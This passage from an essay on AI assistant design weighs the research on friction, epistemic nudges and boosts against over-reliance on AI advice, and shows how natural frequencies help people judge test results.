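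Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an influential test before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others made participants answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

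When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, and those who faced some friction followed it 48% of the time. Friction also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got 49% right on the same meals, so friction recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. The three forms of friction did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer first over simply waiting.

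Participants rated the designs with friction as more complex than those without (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the designs with friction slightly less, but these differences were not significant. The people who liked or trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong, so a company that picked its interface by user ratings could easily end up with more over-reliance.

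Friction may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't both got better at the easier task of finding the right ingredient, but only the first group became significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

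Results with language models are also mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for five workplace tasks. The researchers had put an error in three of the plans. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

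People who examined assumptions missed the errors least often, and people who answered the "what if" questions missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance, so the experiment suggests that some questions work better than others but doesn't show that any work better than asking none. Participants who faced friction were no more likely to find fault with sound drafts. They rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, even though they did worse with them.

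Dropouts make the good result for the assumptions questions less certain. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 people finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the less patient participants gave up, the rest would look careful even if the questions had no effect. However, 59 people finished the version with both sets of questions, so dropout didn't simply rise with the amount of friction.

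All of these experiments gave people separate tasks rather than a long conversation with an assistant. *AI Watchdog* says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tested whether forcing functions protect people from manipulative design in such conversations.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A fall in over-reliance helps only if people don't reject correct advice just as readily. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that a single measure can be misleading, although its experiment added information instead of friction. Participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. When the researchers added explanations and separate advice for each type of data, the share of cases in which participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

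But people had simply become more willing to follow the AI. They followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, and wrong advice 64.6% of the time, up from 56.2%. The gap between the two grew only from 11.6 to 12.8 points. If the AI had been right only a quarter of the time, the same change in behaviour would have reduced the share of good decisions from 49.8% to 45.9%.

Friction could seem to improve judgment when it only makes people trust everything less. The table therefore compares how readily people accepted bad and good items, without and with friction. The sharing figures are average willingness to share, converted to a 100-point scale, and the other figures are percentages.

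| Experiment | Bad items accepted | Good items accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis (sharing headlines) | 34.1 → 30.9 | 39.6 → 40.4 | 5.5 → 9.5 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (sharing headlines) | 40.8 → 37.8 | 44.6 → 43.0 | 3.8 → 5.2 |
| Buçinca and colleagues (finding the ingredient) | 64 → 48 | about 72 → 67 | about 8 → 19 |
| Tao and colleagues (accepting revisions) | 65 → 41 | 81 → 86 | 16 → 45 |

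The gap widened in every case, so friction did more than make people suspicious. But the meal experiment suggests that extra care also makes people less accurate when the AI is right. Buçinca and colleagues found almost the same overall accuracy with friction (57%) as without it (56%). Because a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that people did about 5 points worse with friction when the AI was right. The approximate figures in the table come from this calculation.

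On these rough figures, friction raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the same friction would lower accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Designers therefore can't assume that friction that helped people use an inaccurate AI will also help them use a more accurate one.

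### When does friction become obstruction?

A reminder about accuracy is easy enough to avoid to count as a nudge, because the user can ignore it and lose only a second or two. A button that reveals the AI's answer takes one click. But participants couldn't skip the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, and Tao's students couldn't skip the written reasons. Strictly speaking, these are small requirements rather than nudges, as is the compulsory cooling-off period that Barton and Grüne-Yanoff class as a blocking nudge. They still differ from a ban, since people eventually get what they wanted. But a designer can't defend them by saying that users were free to ignore them, so the benefit has to justify the added time and effort.

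In the classroom experiment, students who didn't simply accept everything took a median of about two minutes to make all eight decisions when they didn't have to give reasons and nearly five minutes when they did, or roughly 22 extra seconds per decision. If an assistant asked users for a reason before they accepted each of 1,000 answers, with the same effect on their choices, they would spend about six extra hours in total. If half the answers were wrong, as in the experiment, this would prevent 120 mistakes, or one for about every three minutes spent. If 5% were wrong, it would prevent only 12, or one for about every half hour. Half an hour is well worth spending to avoid a bad medical decision, but not to avoid getting a film's release date wrong.

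Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that users make a similar calculation when deciding whether to engage with an AI's explanation. *AI Watchdog* summarises evidence from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Designers can therefore make answers easier to check instead of harder to accept. To save the user time on the supplement claim, the assistant could show the trial's raw numbers and the name of the website's owner beside its verdict.

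The experiments provide little evidence on whether friction makes people stop asking questions, which is the most important risk for inquiry. Someone who has to wait before every answer might ask fewer questions or switch to an assistant that replies immediately. Buçinca and Ghosh paid their participants, and Tao's students were in class, so they all had reasons to continue that ordinary users lack. A company could measure this effect by adding friction for a random group of users, then comparing how many users with and without it abandon their question, open the sources and come back the next week.

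What the friction delays also matters. If the assistant asks for a reason before helping the user post about the supplement, she can still investigate the supplement freely. If it makes her wait before showing her the trial, it delays her investigation. Friction becomes obstruction when a substantial number of people who wanted some information give up on getting it. It then works much like a filter, even though the information is still available. Thaler calls friction that keeps people from what they want "sludge".

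Friction can also steer people if designers apply it unevenly. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" whenever someone believes in a supplement, but never when they dismiss one, makes believing more trouble than dismissing. Each question looks neutral, but asking only believers favours one side, as uneven framing of risks does.

Adding friction only to the answers most likely to be wrong would burden users less, without favoring any viewpoint. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, recommend selective "positive friction" to help people reflect on their values, though they admit that it needs more testing. They also want AI systems to warn users when the systems may be failing, so that people know when to question them instead of relying on them. If the assistant in the earlier example could pick out 100 answers containing 40 of its 50 errors, asking for reasons on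 those alone would prevent about 10 mistakes instead of 12, in a tenth of the time. However, Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems are still unreliable at estimating their own uncertainty. An assistant that was confident in a wrong answer would add no friction to it.

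## Can a nudge towards a true belief be justified?

An accuracy prompt leaves the user to judge the supplement for herself, whereas the consensus-first reply pushes her towards a conclusion. Suppose the push works and she comes to doubt, correctly, that the supplement prevents strokes, but she would have believed the article if the assistant had put the same sentences in the opposite order. The order has no bearing on whether the supplement works, so her belief seems irrational even though it is true.

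The philosopher Kengo Miyazono calls this the irrationality problem. It is more serious for beliefs than for behaviour. Someone who saves for retirement only because of a default still ends up with the money, so defenders of behavioural nudges can accept a little irrationality in exchange for the benefit. An epistemic nudge is meant to improve people's beliefs, so any irrationality in those beliefs counts directly against it.

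### Framing compared with withholding

Miyazono compares two ways for a health authority to respond to groundless fears about a vaccine. It could frame the facts favourably, for example by talking about how many people the vaccine will save, or it could withhold information about rare, tragic side effects. Framing looks like the milder method because it leaves people free to look into whatever they like.

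However, withholding seems to produce the more rational belief, even though it interferes more with inquiry. Ken concludes that the vaccine is safe partly because the wording is favourable. Naomi never hears about the rare side effects and reaches the same conclusion from the evidence she has. Her evidence is incomplete, but she may reason well from it, or suspend judgement if she thinks she has too little.

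Miyazono replies that withholding may be worse at producing true beliefs, since it could drive some people towards conspiracy theories. He adds that Naomi was also subject to framing, because the statistics she did see had to be worded somehow. In the supplement case, too, an assistant that leaves out the trial still has to phrase and order everything else.

### Two conditions for a justified nudge

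Miyazono accepts that nudged beliefs are often irrational, but argues that a nudge is justifiable if it meets two conditions:

1. The person is more likely to form a true belief with the nudge than without it.
2. The person is no more likely to form an irrational belief with the nudge than without it.

A nudge that exploits a bias can still meet the second condition, because the same bias would often have affected the person anyway. A vaccine's risks have to be described somehow, and if Ken had read an alarming description, it would have influenced him just as much as the reassuring one did. Whether anyone chose the wording deliberately doesn't matter for this condition.

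Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose an authority wants to correct people who overestimate the number of vaccine accidents, so it shows them a random low number before asking for their estimate. Their estimates may improve, but the authority didn't have to show them a random number, so the nudge adds an avoidable irrational influence. Conversely, wording that changes nobody's mind doesn't make people more irrational, but it doesn't bring them closer to the truth either.

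The order of the supplement reply does fairly well on this test. It meets the first condition if the medical bodies are right and the order changes anyone's mind, though the experiments on order suggest it changes few minds. It seems to meet the second because something has to come first in the reply. But suppose the assistant also says flatly "This does not prevent strokes" when the evidence supports only "There is no good evidence that it does." More users might doubt the article, but this nudge fails the second condition because the assistant could have matched its wording to the evidence.

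It is harder to say whether the assistant may put the article's claim in a subordinate clause. The claim has to appear somewhere, but the assistant could have given it a plain sentence of its own. This is a weakness in the argument that framing is unavoidable. Even if every reply has some frame, some frames may distort people's judgement more than others. If an assistant describes a risk in both positive and negative terms, fewer readers' judgements may depend on the wording.

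Miyazono accepts that a combined frame might be neutral, but he suspects that its readers would still have judged differently under another frame. If the combined frame does make readers less dependent on wording, a one-sided frame fails the second condition. Designers should therefore compare a nudge with the fairest presentation they could have used, not only with the opposite slant.

### Does a nudge give the user a reason?

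The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudged beliefs are usually irrational. He argues that nudges typically work by giving people reasons, even if people don't notice them. When a trustworthy institution makes an option the default or displays a claim prominently, it implicitly recommends it, and following that recommendation is sensible. On this view, a user who gives more weight to the first sentence of an assistant's answer is reasonably treating the sentence's position as a sign of what the assistant considers important.

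Some nudges fit this account well. Levy points out that people are more likely to believe a correction from a source that has nothing to gain from it. An example is a Fox News report that stories about Barack Obama's birthplace were fabricated. This is rational, because such a source would probably need strong evidence before speaking against its own side. An assistant could use the same method by quoting a supplement trade body that admits the trial is weak.

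The psychologist Craig McKenzie and his colleagues have evidence for a similar account of defaults and frames, known as information leakage, in which a default reveals the opinion of whoever chose it. In 2006, they reported that people tended to infer that policymakers recommended the default option, such as joining a retirement plan or becoming an organ donor. This inference helped explain why people stuck with the default.

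Miyazono has three doubts about using information leakage to defend nudges. The first is that a frame that works entirely by implying a recommendation changes people's evidence, so by his definition it isn't a nudge. This is partly a dispute about words, since a designer mainly wants to know whether the resulting belief is rational. The second, more damaging doubt is that McKenzie and colleagues claim only that leakage explains part of the default effect and that some frames leak information, so whatever else contributes to these effects still needs a defence.

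His third doubt is that people may invent the recommendation afterwards. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people's choice between pairs of stockings depended on where the stockings lay, but they said they had chosen by quality. People who say they followed an implied recommendation could be similarly mistaken about their reasons.

Grundmann, in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, also disagrees with Levy. He concentrates on "brute" nudges, which work only on fast, automatic thinking, and argues that most of them bypass reasoning. People often keep a default, for example, because changing it takes effort. In a later reply to critics, Grundmann (2021) adds that making organ donation the default affects the number of donors more than explicit appeals from politicians and doctors do. If defaults worked only as implicit recommendations, it would be odd for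 them to persuade more people than open requests do.

The two also disagree about consensus, which matters for the supplement reply. Levy says that agreement among other people is excellent evidence. Grundmann replies that people follow a majority even when they can see that it is wrong. In an experiment Solomon Asch published in 1951, participants went along with a group's obviously false answer about the length of a line 37% of the time. A medical consensus is much better evidence than agreement among a group of strangers, but some users may defer to it for the same reason Asch's participants deferred to the group.

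Grundmann concedes that Levy's account could explain many nudges, and he calls his own judgement tentative. He imagines a supermarket that tells its customers it has shelved its products at random. Products at eye level then carry no recommendation, but he expects customers to go on slightly favouring them. An AI developer could test Levy's account in a similar way, by randomising the order of points in a reply and telling half the users about it. If the first point kept its full advantage among users who knew the order was random, an implied recommendation couldn't explain that advantage.

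Piedrahita and Vermaire, in *Nudging for Judging that p*, argue that the dispute should be about proportion, because almost any influence gives people *some* reason for a belief. If a well-liked actor appears in a politician's advert, this is slight evidence that the politician deserves trust, but the campaign hopes the actor's voice and charm will persuade people more than this evidence warrants. They therefore count an influence on belief as a nudge only if the strength of the reasons it provides doesn't explain its effect.

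The placement of the consensus in the supplement reply is at best a weak reason to believe it. The placement suggests that the assistant thinks the consensus is important, but the assistant already states the consensus outright. If many users changed their minds because of the placement alone, they would be giving it too much weight.

### Can a nudged belief amount to knowledge?

Grundmann thinks people can gain knowledge from a nudge even when it bypasses their reasoning. In his example, a charismatic party leader called John commits a murder, and a court convicts him on overwhelming evidence. John's loyal followers refuse to accept the verdict. Alicia, the court's public relations manager, presents the trial in a way that makes John seem suspicious and chooses unflattering photographs of him. Mia, one of his followers, comes to dislike him and therefore believes he is guilty.

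Mia isn't responding to the evidence, but some philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge if the person formed it by a method that could not easily have led to a false one. Whether Mia knows that John is guilty then depends on how they describe her method. Believing whatever unflattering pictures suggest is a bad method, but believing what Alicia steers her to believe is a good one, provided Alicia knows the facts, wants Mia to believe the truth, and nudges her systematically and effectively.

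To show why Mia's method might include Alicia, Grundmann adapts an example about the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Every morning, Russell comes downstairs at 8:15 and reads the time from his clock. On odd days of the month, a demon stops the clock at 8:15 and restarts it later, but on even days the clock works properly. Russell forms a true belief every day, and always in the same way. Grundmann thinks Russell knows the time only on even days. If so, whether someone knows something can depend on something outside her mind, such as a clock or an assistant. Grundmann admits that not everyone shares this intuition.

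On one account, a belief is justified if the method behind it is reliable, but knowledge requires a method that could not easily have failed. An assistant that is right 90% of the time might therefore nudge users into justified beliefs without giving them knowledge. The developer's motives also matter, because if the company would be willing to nudge users towards a sponsor's false claim next week, the method could easily have failed even when today's nudge leads to the truth.

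Piedrahita and Vermaire doubt that Mia has knowledge. They imagine a juror who believes that a defendant is guilty only because the prosecutors exploited her racism. Even if he is guilty and these prosecutors use racist appeals only against guilty people, the juror doesn't seem to know that he is guilty.

Two other critics, Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock, suggest that a nudged belief can still rest on evidence, with the nudge providing the final push. Grundmann responds that this isn't true of Mia, because she would have believed that John was guilty even without the evidence. The suggestion works better for the supplement user, because the assistant's reply gives them a good reason to doubt the article as well as a push. If, out of 100 users, 60 would doubt the article's claim and 36 would believe it whatever the order of the reply, the irrationality problem concerns only the other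 4, who would doubt the claim only if the consensus came first.

Even those four might seem to have beliefs that rest mostly on evidence, though Piedrahita and Vermaire disagree. They accept that an irrational influence does no harm if someone's good reasons would have convinced her without it, but they deny that she has knowledge if she needed the influence to make up her mind.

They describe a better way to nudge people into knowledge, which they call an enabling nudge. In their example, Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would stop you from believing something you have good evidence for. Zuzu removes the distraction before it affects you, so you form the belief based on the evidence. Zuzu has nudged you, since she changed your circumstances without giving you new reasons, but your belief is perfectly rational.

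The supplement article might distract readers with a frightening story about a stroke victim. The assistant may undo some of that effect by restating the article's claim in plain language before discussing it. Accuracy prompts and pauses are also enabling nudges when they lead people to use knowledge they already have. The irrationality problem doesn't arise for these nudges, because users end up believing or doubting the claim for good reasons.

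### What if the assistant is wrong?

Each of these defences assumes that the nudger is usually right. Suppose that users would be right 60% of the time without the nudge, and that the nudge moves 20% of them, chosen at random, to the assistant's answer. The other 80% are still right 60% of the time. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, users' overall accuracy rises to 66% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%). If it is right only 50% of the time, their accuracy falls to 58% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%).

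More generally, the change in accuracy is *m*(*a* − *u*), where *m* is the share of users whom the nudge moves, *a* is how often the assistant is right, and *u* is how often those users would have been right without the nudge. The nudge raises accuracy on average only if *a* is greater than *u*. For users chosen at random, Miyazono's first condition requires the same.

A nudge that raises accuracy on average can still lower it sharply on some questions. Suppose that 60% of users would be right about each question without the nudge, and that the nudge moves 20% of users to the assistant's answer. When the assistant is right, the nudge corrects the 40% of moved users who would have been wrong, which raises accuracy by 8 points. When the assistant is wrong, the nudge misleads the 60% of moved users who would have been right, which lowers accuracy by 12 points. If a million people ask a question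 that the assistant gets wrong, the nudge gives 120,000 of them a false belief they would otherwise have avoided.

The result also depends on which users the nudge sways. People who know little about a topic may be easier to influence. Even an assistant that is right only half the time raises accuracy by 2 points if the users it sways would otherwise have been right 40% of the time. But if it mostly sways careful readers who would have been right 80% of the time, it lowers accuracy by 6 points.

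Designers should also compare a nudge with a plain answer that gives the same information, since that is usually the alternative. A good plain answer will already have corrected many users. The more users it corrects, the fewer are left for a nudge to correct, and the more a nudge can mislead when the assistant is wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a nudge moves a random 20% of users.

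| Assistant's accuracy | Users right 60% of the time without the nudge | Users right 80% of the time without the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6 | +2 |
| 70% | +2 | −2 |
| 50% | −2 | −6 |

A nudge that moves 20% of users is also unusually strong. When it points to the correct answer, it raises the share of correct answers by 8 points, far more than the average effect in DellaVigna and Linos's government trials. A weaker nudge produces smaller gains and smaller losses.

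The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but wrongly dismissing the warning signs of a stroke is much worse than wrongly dismissing a supplement. Designers also need to measure the assistant's accuracy on the kind of question they want to nudge people about. An assistant might be right 90% of the time in general but only half the time about new supplements, and a nudge about supplements would then probably do harm.

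### What does a nudge cost in autonomy?

In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch argues that nudges always take away some autonomy, even when the nudger is right and means well. He distinguishes two parts of autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over what you do, and non-alienation is living by your deep commitments. He imagines that he keeps kosher but finds bacon tempting, and that a cafeteria owner puts the bacon away from eye level to help him resist. He can still take the bacon, so he keeps his sovereignty, and he sticks to his commitments when he leaves it.

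But Enoch thinks something is still missing, because the man doesn't keep to his commitments *through* his own choice. A good explanation of why he left the bacon would have to mention where the owner put it. Enoch compares him to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke, so that the archer's skill doesn't explain the hit.

The more a nudge explains what someone does, the more it reduces their autonomy, so the most effective nudges reduce it the most. Enoch doesn't think that simply giving someone information reduces their autonomy. If the owner tells him that a dish contains bacon, she gives him something to reason with. Other philosophers, including W. J. Parmer, also distinguish nudging from giving people new information. On this view, users lose no autonomy when the assistant tells them that medical bodies don't recommend the supplement, but they may lose a little when it puts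 this fact first to persuade them.

The objection may be weaker for beliefs than for choices. In a draft circulated with the paper on nudging, Enoch (2023) doubts that thinking for yourself has any value of its own when you are trying to settle a particular question of fact. It makes sense to insist on choosing your own romantic partner even if your mother would choose better. But if you accept that a colleague is much more reliable than you about whether a formula is a theorem, it is irrational to stick to your own opinion. The user who asks about the supplement likewise relies on a source she hopes knows more than she does.

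But the user can decide how far to trust the assistant only if she knows she is relying on it. When the order of points in a reply influences her without her noticing, she hasn't made that decision. Piedrahita and Vermaire say this kind of threat to autonomy is closer to deception than to coercion. The user still makes up her own mind, but under conditions someone else has chosen.

Enoch regards nudging as a form of manipulation, but he thinks that whether it is wrong depends on what the people involved owe each other. His example is someone who raises holiday plans with a partner only after a good dinner, when she is more likely to agree. Partners owe each other more openness than this, though they may still smile when they ask. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises its assistant as an impartial source of information owes users more openness than a cafeteria owes its customers.

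### Do disclosure and easy resistance help?

In one of the first philosophical discussions of nudging, from 2008, Luc Bovens wrote that there is "something less than fully autonomous" about the decisions nudges produce. He distinguished between announcing a general policy of nudging and making each nudge recognisable, and he wanted a watchful person to be able to spot each one. A note under the supplement answer, saying that the assistant put the medical consensus first because it is the best-supported view, would meet that standard. A line in the assistant's terms of service would not, because it would announce only the general policy.

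Enoch thinks that disclosing a nudge reduces the loss of autonomy but doesn't eliminate it. He imagines a cafeteria that tells customers, on a sign at the door, that it has put the salads at eye level and the fries below. Someone who then picks a salad is still a little less autonomous than someone who picks one for good reasons without a nudge. But he believes that many nudges are not wrong at all if people know about them and have agreed to them.

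Disclosing a nudge doesn't always stop it from working. In a 2018 experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a default to encourage people to contribute to climate protection. Telling participants about its possible influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

This result is only partly reassuring. If a nudge works just as well after disclosure, its designers have no need to keep it secret. But users who know about a nudge and still follow it may be unable to resist it. A good disclosure would make users less likely to follow the nudge when the assistant is wrong, but no less likely to follow it when the assistant is right. It could do this by, for example, explaining why the assistant put a point first. The choice of order then becomes an open recommendation, with an explanation that users can evaluate.

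Other defences of nudging rely on nudges being easy to resist. Yashar Saghai's 2013 definition requires a nudge to be "substantially noncontrolling", so that it preserves people's freedom of choice. This standard is hard to apply to beliefs, because people can't usually choose what to believe. Grundmann instead requires that people remain able to revise the belief when they get more evidence. The supplement user can do this, since she can reopen the article or ask the assistant about the trial.

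However, people can't deliberately resist an influence they haven't noticed, and participants in the ebook and writing experiments rarely noticed which way the AI was steering them. The fact that nudges are easy to resist is therefore a poor defense against the charge of manipulation, though it is a good one against the charge of coercion. An assistant could give people a more realistic chance to resist by offering a button that presents the strongest case for the article's claim first.

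### How nudges fare against the five objections

Interference with inquiry is a much weaker objection to nudges than to filtering, because a user who gets the consensus-first reply can still find the trial and ask about it. This defence fails if designers make information so hard to find that most people give up, but Miyazono points out that such an intervention is no longer a nudge. Users may still object that nobody asked them, but telling them about the nudge and letting them switch it off would largely answer this.

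The objection that nudges bypass reason succeeds against any nudge that persuades people more than its reasons warrant, including exaggerated confidence, but not against plain information or enabling nudges. Arranging the order of a reply to influence users is open to the objection, but only for the few whose beliefs depend on the order.

In practice, the strongest objection to nudging is that the assistant may be wrong. A nudge towards a particular answer is justified only if the assistant is right more often than the users it moves would be if they read a plain answer instead. Designers who have not measured both rates have no good grounds for assuming a nudge will help.

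**Treating people as incompetent.** Even experts are sensitive to order and wording, so it isn't insulting to assume that people in general are. Relying on nudges year after year is harder to defend. Daniella Meehan worries that epistemic nudging leaves intellectual vices such as laziness unchanged. As Grundmann puts her point, a well-meaning nudger misses the chance to make people more resistant to malicious nudgers.

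Evan Riley argued in 2017 that even if individual nudges are defensible, a general programme of nudging risks epistemic injustice, which means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. An assistant would run this risk most clearly if it nudged only users whose spelling or dialect made them seem uneducated. Nudging everyone the same way would avoid singling them out, but it wouldn't answer Meehan's objection. Riley's objection therefore has considerable force against nudging as a long-term policy but little against an occasional nudge.

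One objection to epistemic nudges is that they impose the designers' view of what is worth knowing. Nudges that meet both of Miyazono's conditions don't assume that truth is the only epistemic good, because the second condition gives weight to rationality. If only true belief mattered, the first condition would be enough, and an assistant could exaggerate its confidence whenever this led more people to the truth. But designers still make a value judgement if they decide that false beliefs about vaccines deserve a nudge and false beliefs about astrology don't. They can mostly avoid such judgements by applying the same rule to every topic, such as leading with the best-supported answer. The objection remains strong against a company that picks particular beliefs to correct.

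## How can an assistant teach users to judge claims for themselves?

Even a well-justified nudge helps with only one claim. Suppose the woman who asked about the supplement reads next month that a screening test is "90% accurate". The order of the information in the assistant's reply about strokes won't help her judge that claim, but a long-term boost could.

A boost has to give users something they can do. Herzog and Hertwig point out that telling people not to trust everything online is less useful than showing them how to look up what others say about a website. "Be careful with statistics" is equally vague. A typical long-term boost gives people an explicit rule or a clearer way to set out a problem, and some practice using it. It has worked if they can later solve new problems that look quite different from the ones they practised on.

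### How natural frequencies work

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, describes a problem he gave to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. In a certain region, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of women who have the cancer and for 9% of women who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Most of the gynaecologists (60%) thought the answer was between 80% and 90%, and another 19% thought it was 1%. The right answer is about 9%. Bayes's rule gives it by dividing the probability that a woman has cancer and tests positive by the total probability that she tests positive:

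P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

Someone who answers 90% has probably confused the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The problem becomes much easier if you imagine 1,000 women:

- 10 of them have breast cancer. Of these, 9 test positive and 1 tests negative.
- 990 don't have breast cancer. Of these, about 89 test positive and 901 test negative.

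Of the 98 women who test positive, 9 have cancer. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 98 chance of having cancer, or about 9%.

Both methods use the same information, but the percentages make it harder to see how rare the disease is. The 90% applies to 10 women and the 9% to 990, so the smaller percentage produces far more positive tests. Gigerenzer explains that anyone using the percentages has to multiply them by the shares of women with and without the disease, whereas the counts already include those shares. The four counts (9, 1, 89 and 901) add up to the original 1,000 women, and only two of them, 9 and 89, are needed for the answer.

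If the disease were more common, and 100 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same test would be positive for 90 of them and for 81 of the other 900. A woman who tested positive would then have a 90 in 171 chance of having cancer, or about 53%. A user who has worked through both cases can see why she can't work out what a positive result means from "90% accurate" alone.

By the end of the session, 87% of the gynaecologists could convert the percentages into counts and find the answer. However, they had only just learned the method, so this result gives little evidence of how long they remembered it.

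A natural frequency, in Gigerenzer's sense, counts people who meet two conditions at once, such as having cancer and testing positive. He mentions a 2011 trial that compared statements like "2% had diarrhoea" with "20 in every 1,000 had diarrhoea". The trial seemed to show that natural frequencies were not the best way to present the effects of treatments, but its counts were not natural frequencies and saved no calculation. An assistant therefore can't make statistics clear just by replacing percentages with counts. In the supplement reply, "0.2% to 0.1%" would supply the missing baseline just as well as "2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000".

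### Showing the figures or teaching the conversion

If a user asks about her positive mammogram, the assistant can give her a short-term boost by telling her that about 9 of every 98 women with that result have cancer.

Clear figures can matter a great deal even when people learn no lasting skill from them. In 1995, a British drug safety committee announced that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis (blood clots). The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. They think more women would have made an informed decision if the committee had given these figures.

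The long-term boost is to teach the user to convert the percentages herself. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's 2001 training, whose effects lasted 15 weeks, took less than two hours. It taught people to draw a tree, which works for problems that have nothing to do with mammograms. For example, suppose 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A certain set of symptoms appears in 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. To find out how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis, she would:

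1. Start with 100 patients.
2. Split them into 10 with sepsis and 90 without.
3. Split each group by symptoms, which gives 8 patients with sepsis and symptoms, and 9 with symptoms but no sepsis.
4. Divide the 8 by all 17 patients who have the symptoms, which gives 47%.

How people learn Bayesian reasoning seems to affect how long they remember it. Ruscio, in *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, describes an experiment in which 113 students learned to solve a mammogram problem with Bayes's theorem, a two-by-two table, a grid or a frequency tree. All the groups did equally well on new problems right after the lesson. Four weeks later, the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer problems. An assistant that quizzed its users only at the end of a conversation would miss a difference like this.

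Evidence also suggests that the skill transfers to harder problems. Medical students who learned to use natural frequencies on problems with one test result later solved most problems with two. But all these problems supplied the necessary numbers, and news articles seldom do. A user who reads that a test is "90% accurate" must first realise that she needs to know how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive. An assistant should therefore teach users which numbers to look for as well as how to use them.

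### How an assistant could teach

The simplest method is to add a rule to an answer. After explaining the mammogram result, the assistant might write, "For any test, ask how common the disease is, then imagine 1,000 people taking it." A short rule can work better than a fuller lesson. Herzog and Hertwig describe a 2014 study in which owners of very small businesses learned rules such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers. Their finances improved substantially more than those of owners who took a conventional accounting course. But the owners were trained to use their rules, and a user who already has her answer may not read to the end of the reply.

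An assistant can ask guided questions so that the user does some of the reasoning herself. It could ask how many of 1,000 women she would expect to have cancer, then how many of those with cancer would test positive, and supply a number only when she is stuck. This takes longer than giving the answer, and someone who has just had a worrying test result may reasonably want the answer first.

A language model could give users better practice than a leaflet, because it can write new problems about whatever interests them, comment on each attempt and gradually stop giving hints. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) count this sort of adaptive teaching among the main opportunities AI agents offer individuals, but warn that poorly aligned agents could cause people to lose skills. Sedlmeier, in *Technology for Developing Statistical Thinking*,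 cautions that new technology doesn't automatically teach better than traditional methods, and that a sound theory of learning matters more. A chatbot that drilled users in Bayes's theorem might teach them less well than a frequency tree printed on paper.

The assistant's feedback also has to be right. A wrong answer about one test gives the user one false belief, but if the assistant approves a faulty method, she may get every later test wrong, and she will be more confident because she worked out the answers herself. Developers can reduce this risk by having the assistant teach methods that experts have tested and by checking its arithmetic with ordinary software.

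An assistant could also offer a simulation in which the user draws women from the 1,000 one at a time and sees how many of those who test positive have cancer. In a trial that Herzog and Hertwig describe, some patients with chronic pain learned about the harms of opioids from a simulation and others from a table of facts. Both groups understood the risks better afterwards, but nine months later those who had used the simulation were more likely to have cut down on opioids or stopped taking them.

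### Learning from the assistant's explanations

An assistant can also teach users by explaining its own judgements, such as why it rates the evidence for a supplement as weak. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divides such explanations into nudges and boosts.

Franklin considers local and concept-based explanations closer to nudges, and global and counterfactual explanations closer to boosts. A local explanation covers a single output, such as "I rated this claim as weak because it rests on one trial." A concept-based explanation refers to a general idea that people already understand, such as a conflict of interest. A global explanation describes how the system judges claims in general, for example by how many independent trials support them. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result, such as "I would have rated the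 claim higher if two independent trials had found the same effect."

Explaining what would have changed a claim's rating can teach users to judge claims for themselves if they apply what they learn to other claims. A user who knows that two more trials would have changed the rating knows what to look for next time. But the division between explanations that teach users and those that don't is only approximate, since a user could learn just as much from "it rests on one trial" if she generalised from it. Franklin's account is theoretical, so researchers would still need to test which explanations improve people's judgement of new claims.

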